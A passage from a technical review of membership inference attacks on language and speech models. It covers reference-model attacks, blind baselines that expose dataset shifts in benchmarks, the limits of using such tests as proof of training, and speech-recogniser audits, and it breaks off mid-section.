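The poor results on pretraining data could mean that attacks without reference models miss an existing signal, or that pretrained models hardly reveal membership. In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried to settle this by running a strong attack with the full compute it requires. They pretrained more than 4,000 models with the architecture of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, at sizes from 10 million to about a billion parameters (weights). The training texts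 came from C4, a public collection of web pages. For each experiment they drew a pool of texts and trained every model on a random half of it, so members and non-members came from the same distribution in all the results that follow.

They chose LiRA over RMIA because it reached substantially higher AUCs on their pretrained models, and they used the plain loss as its score. To find out how many reference models LiRA needs, they attacked a 140-million-parameter model trained on about 7 million texts. Going from 1 to 8 reference models trained with each text (and as many without it) raised the AUC by 13.3% in relative terms. Going from 8 to 64 added 7.6%, and from 128 to 256 only 0.2%. They settled on 128 in total, about 64 of which had trained on any given text. The AUC stayed below 0.7 even with the most reference models.

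For the main comparison, they followed the Chinchilla rule, a well-known recipe that prescribes about 20 training tokens per parameter, and made a single pass over the data:

| Parameters | Training texts | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.5 million | 0.592 |
| 44 million | 2.2 million | 0.620 |
| 85 million | 4.25 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 7 million | 0.678 |
| 302 million | 15.1 million | 0.689 |
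| 489 million | 24.4 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 30.2 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 50.9 million | 0.553 |

This column is weak evidence of a trend. In another experiment, the 140-million-parameter model had an AUC of 0.573 rather than 0.678 after one pass over the same amount of text. Hayes and colleagues attribute the gap, which is almost as large as the differences between sizes, to different learning rates and variation between runs. When they instead trained all the sizes on the same 8.3 million texts and repeated each attack 16 times, larger models leaked more.

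Several passes over the data made a clearer difference. With the same number of training tokens, the AUC for the 44-million-parameter model was 0.744 after two passes over half the texts and 0.620 after one pass over all of them. The second pass brought no gain at very low false positive rates. Ten passes over 7 million texts raised the AUC for the 140-million-parameter model from 0.573 to 0.797. With about 500,000 texts, that model's AUC rose from 0.604 after one pass to 0.864 after two, 0.944 after three and close to 1 after thirteen.

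However, smaller training sets did not always lead to more leakage. For 140-million-parameter models trained for a single pass on between 50,000 and 10 million texts, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with about a million texts and was below 0.7 at both ends of the range.

Hayes and colleagues conclude that weak attacks were only part of the problem. LiRA clearly beats chance on pretrained models, so attacks without reference models do miss a real signal. But the signal is small under ordinary training conditions, and they treat LiRA's results as a practical upper bound on what attacks that need less compute could achieve in the same setting. LiRA uses only the loss, so an attack on the model's internal values could in principle exceed this bound. The bound also comes from models with at most a billion parameters, while many developers now train much larger models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.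 The experiments suggest that leakage increases with model size but decreases with training set size beyond about a million texts. Which effect is larger at the scale of current commercial models is an open question.

### How much a single verdict depends on chance

Hayes and colleagues tested how consistently LiRA classifies individual texts by training the 302-million-parameter model 127 times on the same roughly 500,000 texts, changing only the random seed that determines their order. They attacked all 127 models using the same 128 reference models. The training set was about a thirtieth of the size the Chinchilla rule recommends, which made the attack stronger than in the table. The attack's AUC was similar across models, at 0.752 ± 0.007, but its classifications of individual texts varied a great deal.

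They measured this with a flip rate, the chance that two of the 127 models, picked at random, give different verdicts on the same text. If the attack flags a text on a fraction θ of the models, the flip rate is about 2θ(1 − θ). The rate is zero when all the verdicts agree and 50% when they split evenly. Hayes and colleagues call the verdict a coin flip if a statistical test can't distinguish θ from one half. With 127 models, that happens when the attack flags the text on between 52 and 75 of them.

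At a false positive rate of 2%, the attack's decision was as random as a coin flip for 18.4% of members, and 39.8% of members had a flip rate of at least 40%. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 15% of the correct flags were for texts whose decisions were this random. Hayes and colleagues argue that such flags, though correct, reflect chance effects of one training run and are not reliable evidence of membership.

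That seems too strong, because the verdict was a coin flip for only 0.03% of non-members. Members were chosen at random, so the attack would rarely flag most of the coin-flip members if the model had not trained on them, and a flag on one of them is therefore evidence of membership. The record from the LiRA example, whose scores centre on 2 without training and on 4 with it, is similar. At a false positive rate of 2%, its threshold is 4.05, and its score exceeds that 48% of the time when the model has trained on it. The verdict is a coin flip for a member, but a flag is still 24 times as likely for a member as for a non-member. Because members are so often missed, the absence of a flag is only weak evidence of non-membership.

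Training order accounts for some of the randomness in which texts can be detected. In the 140-million-parameter model, texts from the last part of training were easier to detect, and a new random seed changes where a text falls in the order. Longer texts and texts with unusual words also tended to be easier to detect.

An attack can detect that a model was trained on a text even when the model is very unlikely to reproduce it. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores on the 140-million-parameter model, of which 713 were members, and gave the model the first 50 tokens of each. The probability of producing the next 50 tokens exactly was 0.7% for the most exposed text and below 10⁻⁴³ for most of the others.

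### Fine-tuning supplies a reference model

Fine-tuned models are much easier to attack than pretrained ones. The training set is small, the developer often passes over it several times, and the attacker can use the pretrained base model, which is often public, as a reference. The attacker computes both models' loss on the text and subtracts the target's loss from the base model's, which removes much of the variation caused by some texts being harder to predict than others.

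The base model is an imperfect reference because it has seen none of the fine-tuning data, whereas the ideal reference would have trained on everything except the disputed text. Chen, Du and colleagues measured the effect of this difference by fine-tuning Pythia-2.8B, an open model from 2023, for three passes over 10,000 synthetic educational texts. Fine-tuning lowered the loss per token by an average of 0.393 for members and 0.331 for held-out texts from the same distribution. Most of the members' improvement therefore came from the model adapting to the subject and style, and about a sixth came from membership.

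Extreme values also distort averages. Loss dropped very sharply on technical terms that occur throughout the fine-tuning data, in members and non-members alike, and one such term can outweigh everything else in a text. The two groups differed most clearly on tokens that the fine-tuned model predicted worse than the base model did. Chen, Du and colleagues suggest that raising the probability of the technical terms requires lowering that of some other words, and that fine-tuning lowers it less for words in the texts it trains on.

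The window-based attack slides a window of a few tokens along the text and adds up each model's losses inside it. If the base model's total is higher, the window counts as evidence of membership. The score is the share of such windows, averaged over several window sizes. Extreme values have less influence because the size of the difference within a window doesn't affect the score.

Take two invented texts of six tokens each, with these differences between the base model's loss and the target's:

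| Text | Differences | Average | Three-token windows in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member | 0.4, 0.3, −0.1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.27 | 4 of 4 |
| Non-member with one technical term | 9.0, −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, −0.4, −0.2 | 1.30 | 1 of 4 |

An attack on the average would rank the non-member far above the member, while the window count ranks them correctly.

The window-based attack had a mean AUC of 0.839 across eleven datasets, compared with 0.754 for the best of thirteen other attacks. At a false positive rate of 1%, it identified 14.6% of members, compared with 5.2% for the best other attack. At that false positive rate, 62% of the candidates it flags would be members if one candidate in ten were a member, and 13% if one in a hundred were. The non-members in the educational texts were held out from the same distribution as the members, and the other datasets presumably followed the same design.

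Jawad, Xiao and Wu (2026), in *What Hard Tokens Reveal*, also count wins, but only on the tokens that the fine-tuned model finds hardest. Their attack picks the tokens with the lowest probabilities under the target model and computes the share of them to which the target nevertheless assigns a higher probability than the base model does. They tested it on two collections of clinical notes, among other data. For each collection they fine-tuned the models on one half and used the other half as non-members, so both groups came from the same source. Each cell below contains the share of members caught at a false positive rate of 10% and then at 1%:

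| Clinical notes and target model | Loss alone | Whole-text comparison with base model | Hard tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asclepius, LLaMA-3.2-1B | 19.7%; 2.3% | 23.3%; 2.7% | 37.1%; 8.2% |
| Asclepius, Qwen-3-0.6B | 18.9%; 2.2% | 22.1%; 2.5% | 31.3%; 4.8% |
| Asclepius, GPT-2 | 12.0%; 1.3% | 11.7%; 1.2% | 11.1%; 1.8% |
| Augmented Clinical Notes, LLaMA-3.2-1B | 59.0%; 31.5% | 70.7%; 38.8% | 70.6%; 42.5% |
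| Augmented Clinical Notes, Qwen-3-0.6B | 51.4%; 26.4% | 64.3%; 28.4% | 68.6%; 38.4% |
| Augmented Clinical Notes, GPT-2 | 20.0%; 2.2% | 20.8%; 2.0% | 32.2%; 5.2% |

The hard-token attack is usually the best of the three, and its lead matters most at the stricter threshold. But the choice of data affects the results more than the choice of attack. For LLaMA-3.2-1B, using the loss alone identified more members in the second collection than the hard-token attack did in the first. Jawad and colleagues found that the whole-text comparison did better than their own method on film reviews. To learn how much a fine-tuned model leaks, a developer has to test it on its own data with more than one attack.

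Both attacks need the probability of every token in the text, which many commercial services don't return.

### Attacks that see only the answers

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pop Quiz Attack*, use only the target model's text output. They have GPT-4 write four multiple-choice questions about details of each record, such as the author of a web page or the number of chapters in a manga series. They put the questions to the target model and classify the record as a member if at least two answers are right.

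The attack had a mean AUC of 0.873 across four datasets and six models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 2. Three of the datasets described security news, manga and films, and the fourth held synthetic patient records. The researchers fine-tuned the models on half of each dataset and used the other half as non-members, so both groups came from the same source. They chose data published after the models' knowledge cut-offs, so the models were unlikely to know the answers from pretraining. Plain questions worked better than elaborate ones (0.82 against 0.72 in a test on film data), and facts in words revealed more about membership than numbers did.

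These models had memorized their fine-tuning data almost completely. The four open models were fine-tuned for 100 or 200 passes over the data, and in one check the final loss was between 0.0002 and 0.0032. Stopping after three passes would probably lead to much less leakage.

The pass mark of two right answers out of four is also low. Random guessing among four options per question would reach it 26% of the time. Requiring four right answers would cut that to 0.4% but miss more members. A right answer also indicates only that the model learned the fact somewhere. In these experiments the fine-tuning set was the most likely source, but a pretrained model could have learned the same fact from any number of pages, so the quiz would be poor evidence that it had trained on a particular one.

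### Attention and gradients

Attackers who have the model's weights can use more than the loss. *AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) uses attention, the set of weights with which a language model combines information from different tokens. The attack measures how the attention pattern changes from one layer to the next, and how it shifts when the attacker drops or replaces tokens or puts unrelated text in front. A small classifier trained on known members and non-members then predicts membership from these measurements.

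On WikiMIA, a benchmark of Wikipedia passages, the attack identified 87.9% of the passages that were in a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model's training set at a false positive rate of 1%, with an AUC of 0.996. These results are far better than any that Hayes and colleagues achieved on pretrained models, but WikiMIA's members and non-members come from different distributions. The members date from before the model's training cut-off and the non-members from after it, so a classifier can succeed by learning to tell old passages from new ones.

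On MIMIR, a benchmark built from the sources of Pythia's training data, the attack's mean AUC was between 0.83 and 0.87, depending on model size. It is uncertain how closely MIMIR's members and non-members match. Perplexity alone had an AUC of at least 0.86 on the benchmark's program code and mathematics, which would be surprisingly high if they matched closely. The same doubt applies to the results of CAMIA, a 2025 attack that also targets pretrained models. According to Brave's *Membership Privacy Risks in LLMs*, CAMIA raised the share of members caught at a 1% false positive rate from 20% to 32% on MIMIR's scientific papers.

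In *G-Drift MIA*, Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) take one training step that raises the model's loss on the record being tested. They compare the loss, the raw score for the correct token and the model's internal values before and after the step. A simple classifier then uses seven such measurements to decide whether the record was in the training data. They report that this does substantially better than attacks based on confidence, perplexity or reference models. However, they describe the effect inconsistently, with members drifting less than non-members in the abstract but more in the introduction.

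The test data also allow another explanation. Ranjan and colleagues fine-tuned their models on question-and-answer pairs. They made the non-members either from facts too recent for the model to know or by replacing the right answer with a wrong one, yet they describe these as coming from the same distribution as the members. A model may well react differently to "The capital of France is Lyon" than to the true statement even if it trained on neither, and the classifier could be detecting that difference rather than membership.

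## How to tell a real membership signal from a difference between datasets

A membership test is informative only if members and non-members differ in nothing except membership. If they also differ in date, source or format, which is called a distribution shift, an attack can separate them by that difference without any leak from the model. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which every training text, and no other text, starts with the same added phrase. Anyone can then pick out the members by looking for the phrase, even if the model learned nothing from them.

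The problem is common in research on large language models because most developers don't publish their training data, so researchers have to assemble the two groups after the model's release. The members are usually older texts from a source that the developer almost certainly used, and the non-members are texts published after the training cut-off. WikiMIA does this with Wikipedia pages about events, using pages from before 2017 as members and pages from after January 2023 as non-members. A member might describe a hurricane in 2014, and a non-member a referendum in February 2023. A person can sort the two by reading them. A model trained in 2020 will also tend to have a lower loss on the hurricane passage, even if it never trained on that passage, because its training data included other text about 2014 and no reports of events in 2023.

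*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) replaced WikiMIA's members with older Wikipedia text that the target models had not trained on, so that both groups consisted of non-members. The Min-K% attack still separated them with an AUC of 0.7, about the same as on the original benchmark.

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues started with matched groups and then introduced a difference between them. They ran five attacks on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, trained on the Pile, a public text collection with a random split into training and test data. On that split, no attack reached an AUC of 0.6 on any type of text except code from GitHub. The best result on Wikipedia was 0.579, for an attack that uses a second language model as its reference. The researchers then replaced the Wikipedia non-members with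 articles from August 2023 or later. The AUC of the same attack on the same model rose to 0.796, and that of the plain loss attack rose from 0.516 to 0.680.

### Blind baselines

A blind baseline is a classifier that guesses membership from the data alone, without querying the model. If it does better than chance, the groups differ in some way that has nothing to do with the model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built simple ones for eight published datasets. Some looked for dates in the text, some counted words, and some searched for rare words or character sequences found mostly in members. On every dataset, a blind baseline beat the best published attack:

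| Dataset | Measure | Best published attack | Blind baseline | What the baseline used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members caught at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% | Word counts |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 | Word counts |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 | Rare words |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 | Word counts |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | Members caught at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% | Years in citations |
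| arXiv, one month against the next | Members caught at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% | Rare words |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | Members caught at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% | Rare characters |
| Project Gutenberg books | Members caught at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% | Rare words and formatting |

Several of these datasets were built to remove the shift. The Gutenberg set matched members and non-members by original publication date, but the website had since changed its standard preface and the endings of its links, from ".htm" to ".html". With all the formatting removed, the baseline still caught 16.6% of members. In LAION-MI, the non-members' captions had gone through a translation program, which never produced certain characters that occur in a few of the members' captions. Even a one-month gap made a difference on arXiv, a site for research papers. Papers from March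 2023, when GPT-4 was released, were about 25 times as likely as papers from February to mention GPT-4 or a particular conference template.

These comparisons somewhat favour the blind baselines, most of which learned from labelled members and non-members in the same dataset, while an attack such as Min-K%++ uses no labelled examples. The published attacks may therefore still detect membership, but the results show that these datasets can't settle whether they do, which is reason enough to disregard the published success rates.

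Meeus, Shilov and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion in *SoK* (2024). Their baseline counted common words and had an AUC of about 0.99 on WikiMIA, 0.94 on BookMIA and 0.60 to 0.69 on two sets of arXiv papers. On the Pile's random split, its AUC was between 0.48 and 0.55. They then ran eleven attacks on a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, using lightly filtered data from that split. The AUCs ranged from 0.468 to 0.539, and the attacks published as improvements on earlier ones were no better than the rest.

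### Near-duplicates, and how removing them can cause a shift

Even after a random split, members and non-members can share passages. Duan and colleagues found that, on average, over 30% of the seven-word sequences in a non-member Wikipedia article also occur somewhere in the training data. For GitHub code, the average was 77%. This overlap makes the two groups harder to tell apart, so an evaluator might want to remove the overlapping non-members before the test.

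When the researchers kept only non-members with an overlap of at most 20%, the attacks appeared to improve greatly. The AUC of the plain loss attack rose from 0.516 to 0.666 on Wikipedia, from 0.506 to 0.780 on medical papers and from 0.678 to 0.878 on GitHub code. They warned that the filter causes a shift, since it leaves only the non-members that least resemble the training data. Meeus and colleagues confirmed this by using word counts alone to separate members from the filtered non-members, with an AUC of 0.58 on Wikipedia, 0.78 on medical papers and 0.86 on code. A milder filter, which removed only non-members with more than 80% overlap in thirteen-word sequences, left no shift that word counts could detect, except on GitHub code.

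These figures also help explain AttenMIA's high scores on MIMIR, the benchmark that contains both filtered versions. On the unfiltered split, the loss attack had an AUC of at most 0.71 on code and was slightly below chance on mathematics. Zaree and colleagues reported far higher scores for perplexity alone, so they probably used the strict filter, and much of what AttenMIA detected may be the shift rather than membership.

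Wang and colleagues explain how removing duplicates after the split can create a difference between members and non-members. Suppose a collection contains two copies of a rare document. If both land in the training set, the developer deletes one. If both land in the test set and the developer compares test documents only with the training set, both stay. Copies of such documents are then more common among non-members. To avoid this, the developer has to remove duplicates from the whole collection before splitting it.

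An evaluator also has to decide whether an edited copy of a member counts as a member. Duan and colleagues replaced one token in each member with a random one, then ran the loss attack at a threshold that flagged 10% of non-members. The attack flagged none of the edited copies, because one random token raises the loss more than training had lowered it. Yet changing one word of a letter would do little to reassure someone worried about what the model had learned from it.

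### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Newer benchmarks can have the same shifts. WikiMIA-24 only moves the date boundary, and *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) acknowledges that it probably has the same shift as the original. *FiMMIA* (2025) tested recent text and image benchmarks with blind classifiers and found severe shifts in most of them. Only LAION-MI was mostly unaffected, although a baseline from Das and colleagues had already beaten the best attack on it. The two results are compatible because *FiMMIA* measured average separation between the groups, while the baseline picked out a few unusual captions. Audio has the same problem. *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) separated the official training and test recordings of LibriSpeech almost perfectly by acoustics alone.

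The better benchmarks choose members at random. Wang and colleagues rely on the developer's shuffling of the training data. They take a copy of the model saved partway through its first pass over the shuffled data. The texts before that point are members and those after it are non-members. Blind classifiers had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505 on the resulting split of the Pile. None of six attacks was significantly better than chance on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. With 1,000 test texts in each group, however, the standard error of the AUC was about 0.013, so the experiment could easily have missed a true AUC of 0.52. The method also works only if the developer publishes the training data, their order and intermediate copies of the model.

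Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) created the missing comparison model in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. The Allen Institute for AI has published everything needed to repeat the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining. The researchers formed 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert. They then repeated the training, replacing 0.135% of the tokens with the chosen documents. The institute's original model, trained on the same data in the same order without the insertions, served as the reference.

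Comparing the two models on 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, each inserted once, gave an AUC of 0.767 but identified only 3.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. Attacks without a reference model had AUCs within 0.07 of chance. The conditions favoured the attacker because every document began at the start of a training window and no real attacker has such a close reference model.

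The experiment also showed a shift that a reference model can't remove. ArXiv papers that the researchers had not inserted became more likely too, by 0.042 per token on the natural-log scale, because the model had trained on other arXiv papers. An inserted paper gained only 0.023 more than its held-out partner. A tester who used one threshold for all sources would therefore flag many papers just because they came from arXiv. Setting a separate threshold for each source raised the share of members caught from 3.8% to 16.5%.

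### Can a membership test prove that a model trained on a text?

Authors and publishers who suspect a developer of using their work can't arrange a random split in advance of somebody else's training run. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, argue that this makes a sound proof impossible. Their argument has five steps:

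1. To convince a judge, the accuser has to show that the test has a low false positive rate.
2. The relevant rate is the probability that the test would flag this text if the developer had trained the model without it.
3. Estimating this probability requires models trained without the text. Outsiders can't train them, because they don't know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and the cost would be prohibitive.
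4. Testing the existing model on other texts is no substitute for those models.
5. The accuser therefore can't bound the false positive rate, and a positive result proves nothing.

The fourth step needs the most defence. Zhang and colleagues ask us to imagine a text on which models trained without it have a loss of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, by chance. On all other unseen texts, the loss is 1. A test that flags losses below 0.5 never flags those other texts, so its false positive rate appears to be zero, but for the text in dispute it is 50%.

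To reduce differences between datasets, Meeus and colleagues suggested comparing texts from just before and just after the training cut-off. Word counts could hardly separate arXiv papers chosen this way (AUC 0.534). But the method works only for texts published near the cut-off, and stated cut-offs can be wrong. The developer may also have collected a particular source long before the cut-off, in which case all the supposed members from that source are non-members.

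Unpublished drafts, which have also been suggested, are not a fair comparison for a published work, because publication changes the rest of the training data. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could as easily have published "Leo Osborne and the Philosopher's Stone". A model trained on Wikipedia but on none of the novels would still assign a higher probability to the text with "Harry Potter" in it, because many Wikipedia pages mention him.

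The argument is convincing for closed commercial models, but its third step does not hold for every model. For OLMo 2, the Allen Institute has released a second run with the same data in a different order, and Banaei and colleagues found that using it as the reference preserved 92% of the attack's advantage over chance. Zhang and colleagues also accept that membership inference is sound in the laboratory, where the researchers control the training data. Deliberate manipulation also makes it harder to rely on a test as proof. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) shows that someone can cause false positives or false negatives by planting altered texts on the web.

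### Planted data and verbatim reproduction

Zhang and colleagues propose ways around their own argument. One is for the publisher to plant a canary, such as a random nine-digit number, in each article before the developer collects the data. As in a secret-sharer test, the accuser later ranks all possible strings by the model's loss, and then checks whether the planted one is among the top k. If the model never trained on it, the choice of string was independent of the model, and

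false positive rate ≤ k / number of possible strings

This holds for any model, because only k strings can be in the top k and a randomly chosen string is unlikely to be one of them. With a billion possible numbers, a randomly chosen one has at most a 1% chance of ranking in the top ten million. This requires that nobody else repeat the string, so it should be meaningless and preferably invisible to readers. The coin flips in the OLMo 2 experiment work the same way, with two candidates in each pair.

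The bound limits false accusations but doesn't guarantee that the test will detect anything. A developer's cleaning software may strip out hidden text, and a string the model saw once may leave too faint a trace to detect. Planting also can't help with works that are already online, and neither can a statistical watermark, which slightly favours a secret list of words throughout a text. According to Zhang and colleagues, such a watermark can be detected with high confidence if at least 5% of the training text carries it.

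The other way to show that a model trained on a text is to get the model to reproduce it. If the accuser tries a limited number of prompts, and each could plausibly continue in a vast number of ways, a long exact match is very unlikely to be luck. Zhang and colleagues put the false positive rate at roughly the number of prompts divided by the number of plausible continuations. A model that continues the opening of a news article with several exact sentences therefore almost certainly trained on them. Continuing "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" is not evidence of membership, because that prompt has few plausible continuations.

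The formula assumes that all continuations are about equally likely, and nobody can count them, so it shows why the evidence is strong but doesn't give an exact error rate. A match also doesn't show where the developer found the text, which could have been quoted on another website. A model may be very unlikely to reproduce a text it trained on, so failure to reproduce a text is poor evidence that the developer left it out.

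### Pooling many records

A signal too faint to identify one text may be detectable across hundreds. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that on language models membership inference works only when the tester pools many documents. Maini and colleagues developed a version of this called dataset inference. An author supplies published texts and comparable texts that the developer can't have seen, and a neutral examiner proceeds as follows:

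1. Divide both sets into two halves.
2. Compute 52 membership scores for every text in the first halves, and fit a linear model that learns which scores separate the published texts from the private ones.
3. Apply that model to the second halves, which gives each text a single combined score.
4. Use a t-test to check whether the published texts score more like members on average.

On Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model, the method distinguished training data from test data in all 20 parts of the Pile, with p-values below 0.1, using at most 1,000 texts per set. It produced no false positives when both sets came from the test data, but zero errors in 20 comparisons is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 14%.

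Pooling also makes a distribution shift easier to mistake for membership, because averaging over more texts reduces random noise but not systematic differences. If the average scores of two sets of non-members differ by a tenth of a standard deviation because of style, the AUC for single texts is 0.53, which a blind baseline could easily miss. With 1,000 texts in each set, the expected p-value is about 0.01, and the developer could be wrongly accused of training on one of them.

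*Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Maini and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this failure. The researchers shuffled one blogger's posts, split them at random and fine-tuned a Pythia model on one part. Dataset inference then compared two parts that the model had not trained on and wrongly reported one as training data, with a p-value of 0.002 or lower. A text classifier could barely tell the parts apart, with AUCs from 0.52 to 0.59. The researchers had taken 5 to 25 passages from each post, and the gap between the parts tended to widen with more passages. Passages from one post share a topic, so a test that treats them as independent overstates the evidence. Counting each post as one observation would probably have prevented some of the false positives.

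They propose generating the comparison texts. Asking GPT-4 to paraphrase the posts didn't work, because a classifier recognised the paraphrases with an AUC of 0.99, partly by words such as "remarkable" and "moreover". They instead trained a generator on the author's writing and had it complete passages. They then trained one classifier on the text alone and another on the text plus the membership scores. Only the second classifier's advantage over the first counts as evidence of membership. They report reliable detection with few false positives, but the correction can only remove differences that the text classifier learns.

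Pooling gives high statistical power when the pairs are truly matched. In the OLMo 2 experiment, 13 pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting training at the 5% significance level. Reaching the same chance took 14 pairs with the independently ordered run as the reference, and 87 pairs with the model from before the final training stage as the reference.

### A checklist for membership tests

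1. **Split at random before training.** Remove duplicates from the whole collection first. Split by whatever the claim is about, so that all passages from one post, or all recordings of one speaker, end up on the same side.
2. **Run blind baselines.** Use several, including one that looks for rare features, and report both the AUC and the share of members caught at a low false positive rate. A result near chance rules out only the differences that those classifiers could find.
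3. **Check for near-duplicates.** Measure how much the non-members overlap with the training data, and report results with and without the overlapping ones. After any filtering, run the blind baselines again.
4. **Fix the threshold on separate data.** Choose it before looking at the test records, and check the false positive rate for each source separately.
5. **Give a confidence interval at low false positive rates.** With 1,000 non-members, a rate of 1% rests on ten records, and the true rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) recommends calculating how probable the observed number of correct flags would be by chance. In *CheckMIABench*, one attack caught 2.5% of members at a 1% false positive rate on the smallest model, or about 25 members for every 10 non-members. If flags fell on both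 groups equally, a result at least that lopsided would have a probability of 0.8%. But the table contains 30 combinations of attack and model, and if they were independent, at least one would look this good by luck about 22% of the time. On the largest Pythia model tested, the same attack caught 0.6%.

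## Membership inference on speech and audio models

An automatic speech recognition (ASR) system turns a recording into text. A tester with a recording and its correct transcript can count the system's mistakes, which should be fewer if the recording was in the training set. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words one has to insert, delete or replace to correct the system's transcript, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If a speaker says "the meeting starts at nine" and the system writes "the meetings start at nine", two of the five words are wrong and the rate is 40%.

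Most of this research uses LibriSpeech, a public collection of about 1,000 hours of audiobook readings. Dong and colleagues showed that its official test recordings differ acoustically from its training recordings, so a fair test has to draw members and non-members from the same part of the collection.

### Attacks on transcripts

The first attacks on speech recognisers used little more than the recognisers' transcripts. In *The Audio Auditor*, Miao, Xue and colleagues (2019) tried to determine whether a given person's voice was in the training set. They trained a reference recogniser on 360 hours of LibriSpeech and had it transcribe recordings of its training speakers and of other people. For each recording, they noted how similar the transcript was to the correct one, which characters were missing or extra, how long the recording was and how fast the person spoke. They summarised these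 features across each speaker's recordings with statistics such as the average and the variance. They then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to distinguish training speakers from the others using these summaries.

The forest classified 78.8% of speakers correctly on a target trained on another 100 hours of LibriSpeech, and at most 72.6% and 66.9% on targets trained on two other collections. Accuracy on member speakers peaked at 93.6% when the tester submitted recordings from the training set and was much lower with other recordings of the same people, so the forest was partly detecting recordings rather than speakers. Miao and colleagues don't state which part of LibriSpeech their non-member speakers came from, so the results may partly reflect differences between the parts.

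They also tried the method on Apple's Siri and reported 89.8% accuracy, but the trial provides hardly any evidence about Siri. Of its 58 test cases, six were sets of recordings by one iPhone owner, who had often let Apple use Siri recordings for improvement, and the other 52 came from LibriSpeech readers. Answering "non-member" every time would have been right in 52 cases, or 89.7%. All six positive cases also had the same voice, so the trial couldn't separate membership from anything else distinctive about that person. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't confirm that Apple had trained on the owner's recordings.

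*Evaluating the Vulnerability of End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Models* (Shah, Szurley and colleagues at Amazon, 2021) tested whether an attacker could tell if a single recording was in a model's training data. Members and non-members both came from LibriSpeech's training recordings and included the same speakers, which avoids the problem with the official split. The attacker received the target model's four best guesses at each transcript and the likelihood it assigned to each. The target's word error rate was 8.7% on members and 14.8% on non-members.

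With equal numbers of members and non-members, the attack's precision and recall (its true positive rate) were both above 60%. A reference model trained on TED talks worked nearly as well as one trained on the target's own data, so the attacker didn't need to know much about the training set. The word error rate was the most useful feature, and the likelihoods added little. Shah and colleagues suggest that this is because a recogniser searches for the best whole sentence, and so may pass over individual words that it gives a very high probability.

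The attack's precision varied greatly between speakers and exceeded 75% for about 39% of them. When the researchers regularized the target strongly, the attack's overall accuracy fell to 52%, but its precision was still above 75% for 25.3% of speakers. They conclude that regularization leaves these people exposed. However, chance alone could produce a figure close to 25.3%. The test had roughly 3,000 recordings in each group, and LibriSpeech has at least 1,500 speakers, so many speakers probably had only a few recordings flagged as members. If a speaker has two flagged recordings and the flags are random, both will be members a quarter of the time. To show that particular speakers are more exposed, the researchers would have had to repeat the test on other recordings of the same people.

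### Speech encoders

A speech encoder turns a recording into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each short stretch of sound. Developers train encoders on recordings without transcripts, then build recognisers and other products on top of the encoders. An encoder doesn't produce a transcript, so an attacker has no transcription errors to count and has to work with the vectors.

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Self-supervised Speech Models* (2022), Tseng, Kao and Lee attacked four encoders, including the widely used HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. To test a recording, they computed the average distance between the vectors the encoder produced for it, and took a high average as a sign that the recording was in the training data. To test a speaker, they averaged the vectors of each recording and measured how similar these averages were across the speaker's recordings.

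They then improved the attack without using any known members. They scored recordings from outside the training set, labelled the 500 highest-scoring ones as members and the 500 lowest-scoring ones as non-members, and trained a small network on these made-up labels. For speakers, they used the same method but labelled only one speaker as a member and one as a non-member. The resulting AUCs were between 0.827 and 0.936 for recordings and at least 0.9995 for speakers.

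These results are not reliable evidence of leakage, because the members came from LibriSpeech's training recordings and the non-members from its official development and test recordings. Tseng and colleagues got similar results with non-members from VCTK, a separate collection of English speech, but the VCTK recordings differ even more obviously from the members.

They also trained one encoder, TERA, on reversed recordings and attacked it with the normal versions. The AUC fell from 0.843 to 0.765 for recordings but rose from 0.995 to nearly 1 for speakers. They conclude that reversing the audio is a poor defence. But one would also expect the speaker result if the attack mainly detected recording conditions, which it could do whether or not the encoder had memorized anything.

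### Losses and added noise

Teixeira, Pizzi and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Membership Inference in ASR Model Auditing with Perturbed Loss Features*, considered an audit that requires the developer to give the tester more access. The tester can use the recogniser's raw output probabilities to compute the loss on the correct transcript. The likelihoods in the Amazon study were less informative because they measured the target model's confidence in its own transcripts, whether or not those were correct.

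The target was trained for 60 passes over 300 hours of LibriSpeech, and the researchers compared four kinds of features:

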